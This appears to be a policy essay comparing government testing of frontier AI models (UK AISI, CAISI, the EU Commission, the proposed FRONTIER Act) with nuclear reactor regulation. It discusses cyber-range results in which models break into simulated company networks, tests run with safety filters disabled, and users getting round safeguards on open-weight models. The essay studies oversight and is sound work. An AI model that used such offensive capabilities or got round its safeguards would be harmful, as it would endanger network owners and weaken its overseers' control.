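Generality also makes a model's benefits hard to estimate. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. NRC staff reviewing the AP600 compared a calculated temperature with a legal limit and did not have to estimate the value of electricity. An AI auditor would have to weigh the chance of a terrible attack against better cancer diagnosis, cheaper software and uses that nobody has thought of yet, and competent people could do that honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

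### Political control

Some critics think government testing is undesirable even if it works. Sexton favours mandatory vetting, but warns that giving the executive branch power over releases would invite more episodes like the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's Fable 5. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but officials responded to it very differently, and asks whether they were predisposed to punish Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. If an intelligence agency did the reviews, outsiders could also seldom check its reasons.

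But the government took that action while testing was voluntary, so keeping testing voluntary doesn't keep politics out. A statute could at least limit what officials may do. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way.

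These limits would make an arbitrary order harder to defend, though even 45 days off the market could do severe damage. They also do nothing to stop officials from going easy on a developer they like.

### What scholars have taken from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four subjects: the early years of atomic energy, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last bears directly on whether a regulator can know enough. Hatz cites about seven works on that subject, several of which also draw on aviation or medicine, and finds them fairly optimistic that AI regulators can adapt methods from other dangerous industries.

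Her review also lists critics' reasons for thinking the comparison misleads. They say that AI is software and hard to detect, that it changes faster than nuclear technology, that private companies dominate it, and that governments don't agree about its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against policies that failed, or make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom she covers, conclude from events in the 1940s that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations as well as other countries' trust.

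Hatz is right about these uses, but none of them shows that an AI regulator could acquire independent expertise. That claim depends on the two cases being alike in the relevant ways. Her method also can't show how often the comparison misleads people, because she selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations and left out those that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case.

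Many of the criticisms concern weapons rather than power stations. Koonin argues that international inspectors can find enrichment plants but could not tell a computer training a dangerous model from one forecasting the weather. A domestic regulator has an easier task, since it already knows where the handful of leading developers are. Koonin's better point is that regulators have less leverage over AI companies than over banks. Banks submit to supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or release its model for anyone to copy. Moving abroad would help a company less if the law covered everyone selling to Americans, but no regulator could recall a model that people had already downloaded.

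### Licensed private verifiers

Many people who doubt that officials can test models themselves want them to license private firms to do it. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation. To get a licence, the organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. It could then demand the developer's unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the government at the same time, describing any limits on its access.

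The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this would use the industry's specialists while the Commerce Department set the criteria and stepped in only in an emergency. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that the bill doesn't write one testing method into law. Verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licences of those whose work failed.

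Private verifiers would also compete for very few customers. With five developers in the market, a verifier that lost one would lose a fifth of its possible business, and the developers would choose whom to hire. Khan suggests rotating auditors or having someone else select them. She also questions why a private market is needed. Governments usually turn to outside assessors when officials have too much work, and with only about five companies to assess, the government might do the job sooner and more independently. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the bill for NSA reviews, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, MeriTalk reports.

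A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would judge the verifiers, with advice from expert panels. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, and GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. But *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The bill provides no budget for the office and no special power to hire experts, and it gives the office 180 days to write most of the rules. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISSI, under its previous name, and allowed it to pay staff above the civil service scale.

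The office could hardly rely on disasters to reveal which verifiers were careless, because disasters should be rare even if the checking is poor. It would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests, which takes the kind of staff the bill doesn't fund. Under the licensing scheme, the government would therefore need less expertise of its own, but it would still need some.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is not yet clear what the new majority will do about AI. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

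### Annual audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an outside audit every year. The FRONTIER Act would impose a similar duty nationally, in addition to the licensed verifiers' work. The first version of the bill would have stopped states from adding their own audit rules. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-sponsor, released a summary of a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

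An audit of this kind mainly checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. That is useful, but the plan itself may be poor. In 1971 an auditor could have confirmed that a reactor vendor had met all of the AEC's interim criteria, even though the vendor had relied on a computer code that some of the AEC's own experts didn't trust.

Khan adds that hardly anyone is yet qualified to audit a frontier developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the annual auditors would have to be competent and have no financial stake in the company, but they wouldn't need a licence. Their work would be judged mainly by people reading the published reports, which would leave out the sensitive parts. The government could ask for more, but it would need people who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

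### Evaluators inside the companies

Koonin sees merit in treating AI developers more like banks, which government examiners supervise continuously and in confidence. Developers would keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and accidents, and the examiners could require changes before a problem became a crisis. An evaluator working inside the company could also follow a model during training, which would make it easier to keep up with the pace of development.

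Since the late 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants, and it moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. But being on site doesn't guarantee that an inspector learns much. The Kemeny commission found that NRC inspectors had relied heavily on the utilities' own records.

Evaluators' independence depends heavily on who employs them. If a developer chooses them and can dismiss them, they have a reason to avoid a serious dispute. If they work for the government, supervisors who also understand the technology can protect them and check their conclusions. If they may publish without the developer's approval, outside researchers can check their work too, but developers would probably show them less.

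### Dividing the work

Merlin Stein and colleagues try to settle which checks a government should do itself. (This is not the Stein who wrote about the NRC's independence.) In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), they compare nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and arrive at a three-step test. The case for a public body is stronger when:

- a failure would do great harm;
- the auditor needs to see sensitive information;
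- and checking the company's claims is expensive.

For advanced AI, they conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those in which testers can see some or all of a model's inner workings. Private firms could do much of the rest under public supervision, including, according to Hatz's summary of the proposal, audits of a company's management and security.

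This division of work is better than leaving either side to do everything. A government that tests some models itself has a basis for judging private auditors, because its staff know what a good test looks like and can compare results. The NRC did something similar with the AP600, letting Westinghouse supply most of the evidence but repeating the important calculations itself.

Somebody would still have to check the public testers. An outside body like the nuclear safeguards committee could review their work and publish its opinion, and British or other foreign testers could examine the same model. Neither check would help much if the public body were too small to do the tests. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of employees for auditing, as it has in nuclear safety. At the Software Engineering Institute's cost of about $186,000 per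 employee, CAISSI's $10 million would pay for about 54.

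## What government AI testers have achieved, and what they needed from developers

Governments have already tested advanced AI models and reached conclusions that the developers did not supply. In 2026 UK AISI found that a model could take over a simulated company network from start to finish. It could run this test only because Anthropic gave it access to the model. CAISI found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek was months further behind the best American models than DeepSeek's figures indicated. CAISI did not need permission to test it, because DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to download.

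### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years. It began its work on hacking by questioning chatbots, then moved on to self-contained puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time.

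UK AISI built "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses, because a real attacker has to carry out dozens of connected steps and a puzzle tests only one skill at a time. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In each run it could use up to 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. It was still improving when it reached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

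The simulated company was an easy target. It had no security staff, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the model initial access to the network and told it to attack. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It could not say how the model would do against good defences. Unlike LOFT's engineers, UK AISI had the full-sized product, but it tested the model on a small, simplified network. Like them, it has to judge how far its results apply to the real world.

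Anthropic later gave UK AISI a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved further into its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower involves industrial equipment, and the earlier version had never completed it because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers in the same network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

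UK AISI concluded that testing a later version of the same model can change its estimate of what AI can do. It could learn this only because Anthropic gave it the later version. An American reactor's owner generally needs the NRC's approval before making a change that significantly affects safety, but no British law requires a developer to send UK AISI each new checkpoint.

Developers also control the system-level safeguards, which are filters around a model that block dangerous requests. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISSI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they tested the closed American models with these safeguards disabled. The public versions have them switched on.

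Testing only the public version would have shown how well the model and its filters together resist misuse. That is useful, but it would not show what the model could do if someone stole it or got round the filters. Asking for an unfiltered version is much more intrusive than asking for a user account, and developers have apparently agreed to it without any law compelling them.

### How much ten runs can show

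Three successes in ten is a small sample. Let p be the model's true success rate, the share of runs it would complete if UK AISI could repeat the test indefinitely. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the result is compatible with any value of p for which

|0.3 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

The right-hand side is roughly the largest gap between the true and observed rates that chance would normally produce in ten runs. Solving for p gives a range of about 11 to 60 per cent. The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 gives about 31 to 83 per cent, so the two ranges overlap a good deal.

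The improvement between the two checkpoints might therefore be partly luck. If two equally capable versions completed 9 out of 20 runs between them, the first would have three or fewer of those successes about 18 per cent of the time by chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not, and this is better evidence of improvement.

UK AISI would need about 80 runs to measure a rate near 30 per cent to within 10 percentage points. At 100 million tokens a run, testing one model on one range could take 8 billion tokens.

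For some decisions this precision doesn't matter. Even if the true rate were only 11 per cent, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. One complete run is enough to show that a model has the ability, and so to raise an alarm. Officials would need many more runs to clear a model for release on the strength of such a test, because a model that failed all ten might still succeed in up to about a quarter of attempts.

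### Testing a model without asking

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. CAISSI has evaluated several such models from China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026 under the centre's earlier name, is the clearest example of a government checking a developer's claims about an AI model.

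DeepSeek's own test results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of difficult science questions, and got the same result, so any later disagreement with DeepSeek's results was unlikely to come from a setup error.

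The staff then gave V4 Pro and several American models nine sets of problems, which they had chosen before seeing any results. Two of the sets were private, which matters because published questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. CAISI built one of the private sets, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

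To combine the results, CAISSI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each problem as a question with a difficulty δ. The model solves the problem with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. CAISI reports the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten. V4 Pro scored about 800, Opus 4.6 about 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, about 1,260. The formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 76 per cent chance of solving a problem that V4 Pro would solve half the time, and GPT-5.5 about a 93 per cent chance. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

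The single score hides an uneven pattern. On the three mathematics tests V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6, and on the science questions that CAISSI had used to check its setup it was only a point behind. It fell well short on the tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
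| Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which its model did best, or the model may have learned from problems like the published ones. CAISI's methods could also explain part of the gap. It limited the tokens each model could use on some tasks, estimated V4 Pro's hacking result from a sample of the puzzles, and acknowledges that its scores on one public programming test tend to be lower than other testers'. But it controlled the token budgets and the surrounding software for all the models, so these choices should affect the comparison less than they affect any single score.

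This is confirmatory analysis much as the NRC practises it, except that CAISSI's staff needed neither a licensing law nor DeepSeek's cooperation.

Government testers borrowed some of their tools. CAISI based its hacking puzzles on a platform developed by Arizona State University, and OpenAI wrote one of the science tests. A competitor's test could favour its own models, although V4 Pro did slightly better on this one than Anthropic's model. Shared computer codes raised a related problem in the AP600 review.

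### What open-weight tests can't do

A government can test an open-weight model freely only after the developer has released it. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks later. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. According to a summary from NIST (2026), GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but people who run such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards anyway.

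Three weeks is fast compared with reactor research, but by then anyone could have kept a copy of the model. The findings could help companies decide whether to use it and help officials prepare for its misuse. They could not stop its release, whereas the NRC can stop a reactor from starting up.

The joint test of Kimi K3 shows how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in the summer of 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on average and the leading American models 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten runs, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Kimi K3 also did not refuse to help with the attacks.

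These results make it less likely that testing open-weight models could replace access to closed ones. The most dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in models that only the developer can share. Government scientists can still practise on open-weight models. A tester who has run the same network attack on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 will have a better idea of what to ask for when a closed model arrives.

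### CAISSI's tests of closed models

CAISI depends on agreements with developers for access to closed models. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, let NIST receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover all frontier developers.

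In May 2026 CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also let it test models before release. It had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House then told CAISI to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times.

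Outsiders therefore can't judge CAISI's work on closed models nearly as well as its work on DeepSeek. Its recent published assessments have focused on Chinese open-weight models and used American ones mainly for comparison. It may have tested the American models just as thoroughly before their release, but nobody outside can check which versions it received, how long it had them or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

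### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave national security agencies a separate way to test unreleased models. It provides for classified cyber tests and lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access. A developer can also ask the government whether a model still in development meets a secret threshold.

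The developer and the government together choose the first outside customers, which the order calls trusted partners. These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The agencies have to protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks by their staff.

Developers can refuse all of this. The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for a new model. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the agencies met their 60-day deadline for designing the scheme. The government and the developers were still discussing the next steps at that point.

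The agencies contribute secret knowledge of how attackers and defenders work, much as nuclear weapons officials contributed their own secret knowledge when they tested Claude. The agencies need the developer to provide the model. They may also get a lot of data, because the Congressional Research Service expects developers who take part to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

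The Service also lists several weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find a problem. The order provides no new money. And if federal agencies collect sensitive details of many companies' models, the agencies' computers become an attractive target for spies.

The secrecy also makes it hard to assess the agencies' judgement, which is why the Federation of American Scientists wants outside research centres to assess models under the order. CAISI explained its DeepSeek tests in enough detail for others to find fault with them. Even competent testers make mistakes, and the NRC's research was better because people outside the agency could sometimes find them.

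### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has gone further in law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, and extra duties on those that sell the most capable ones. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to show whether the company has complied, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the developer's usual online connection or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

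These powers are closer to a nuclear regulator's than any that UK AISI or CAISI has. But an AI developer, unlike a reactor applicant, does not need the Commission's approval before selling its model. The Commission does not seem to have announced any compulsory evaluation so far. The threat of one may be enough to make companies answer its questions, but without a published case there is no good evidence of how well its staff would use the access they could demand.

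### What testing costs

CAISSI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to a November 2026 report by the Associated Press. That implies a UK AISI budget of about $80 million. At the Software Engineering Institute's cost per employee, $80 million would pay for about 430 people, which is close to the hundreds that Merlin Stein and colleagues suggest for a large country. The same calculation gave about 54 for CAISSI. Neither body spends all its money on staff, so the real numbers would be lower, but UK AISI could still employ far more people.

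Large tests could use up CAISSI's annual budget quickly. If each cost $220,000, about 45 would spend all of it.

NIST says CAISSI will concentrate on cyber security, biological risks and chemical weapons. If five developers each released a model every four months, or 15 models a year, and CAISSI ran one $220,000 evaluation on each subject for every model, the total would be about $9.9 million, leaving almost nothing for salaries. Many useful tests probably cost far less. Developers might also let CAISSI use their models free, but it would then depend on them for computing as well as access.

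Testers also have to keep replacing their tests. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. UK AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of what it could use on the cyber ranges. UK AISI is now building ranges with active defences, because undefended ones will soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

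Other kinds of testing may need more human attention. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight, but now need to check every step, since the agent might have made a serious mistake on the way to the right result. A computer can check the final result, but an experienced person has to decide which steps matter and what counts as a mistake. UK AISI can more easily afford such people and can also give them a steadier place to work.

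### CAISSI's changing leadership

The Trump administration has changed its mind about what it wants from the US centre. It dropped "Safety" from the centre's name in 2025 because, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Within a year, worries about AI hacking had led the administration to sign more testing agreements.

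The centre's leaders have changed almost as often. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, his replacement lasted only a few months, according to the Associated Press. The head of NIST has since also been acting director. Other staff have left too.

White House officials have meanwhile taken more control of the centre. On 12 October CNA, relaying a report in The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the report, Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

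In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some people think the arrangement could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials might alter or suppress findings that displease the industry.

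CAISSI apparently had little part in the decision to suspend Fable 5, and better access to the White House could fix that. But if its staff depend on presidential advisers for influence, those advisers can also take it away. Transformer argues that a larger budget alone might not give the centre enough authority, partly because Congress has never written its duties into law. By contrast, Section 205 gave the NRC's research office a legal purpose that a new president can't simply rewrite.

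CAISSI also has promotional duties. On CAISSI's mission page, NIST tells it to serve as the industry's main contact in government, oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of international standards. The AEC's critics objected to a similar conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A finding that DeepSeek lags behind American developers suits an agency with those aims, though critics can check CAISSI's published methods. CAISSI has also published findings less flattering to American developers, including GLM-5.2's strength among open-weight models.

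### Fewer published results

In June 2026 Cairncross and other officials told CAISSI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Hindustan Times. The centre continued to test models and share its findings inside government. NIST still released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the Kimi K3 assessment six days later. Officials may have made an exception for these because both are Chinese open-weight models. CAISSI appears to have published no model assessments since, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

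It has continued to publish guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft issued on 24 November, covers how to measure "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with an AI model than without one. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Anyone can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. Guidance like this can improve other people's tests, but it doesn't reveal CAISSI's findings about particular models.

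OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISSI more money and responsibility, whereas the reactor vendors of the 1960s mostly thought the AEC's safety research was unnecessary. But OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer a civilian tester it already knows. The Hindustan Times reports that analysts expect companies to worry that national security officials might delay their releases.

The administration is also asking developers to arrange more of their own checks. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked the Associated Press what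 role remains for government testers if the companies choose their own. One answer is that a developer can't dismiss UK AISI or CAISSI for finding something embarrassing, as it could an auditor, though it can stop giving them its models.

### The testers compared with the NRC

UK AISI and CAISI have both shown that they can question developers' claims intelligently. But the NRC has much more power to get the information it needs, because companies can't run a commercial reactor without its permission.

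| Body | Data | Access | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Applicants must supply it to get a licence. Public experiments fill some gaps. | Inspectors can enter plants. Damaging tests need smaller rigs. | Its own staff and codes, plus the national laboratories, but many experienced people have left. |
| UK AISI | It produces its own test results. Developers decide what else to share. | Developers grant it voluntarily, sometimes before release. Open-weight models need no permission. | It builds its own tests and compares rival companies' models, on about $80 million a year. |
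| CAISSI | It produces its own test results but has apparently published no model assessments since July 2026. | Voluntary for closed models. Open-weight models need no permission. | Good published work on open-weight models, but only $10 million a year and no permanent director. |
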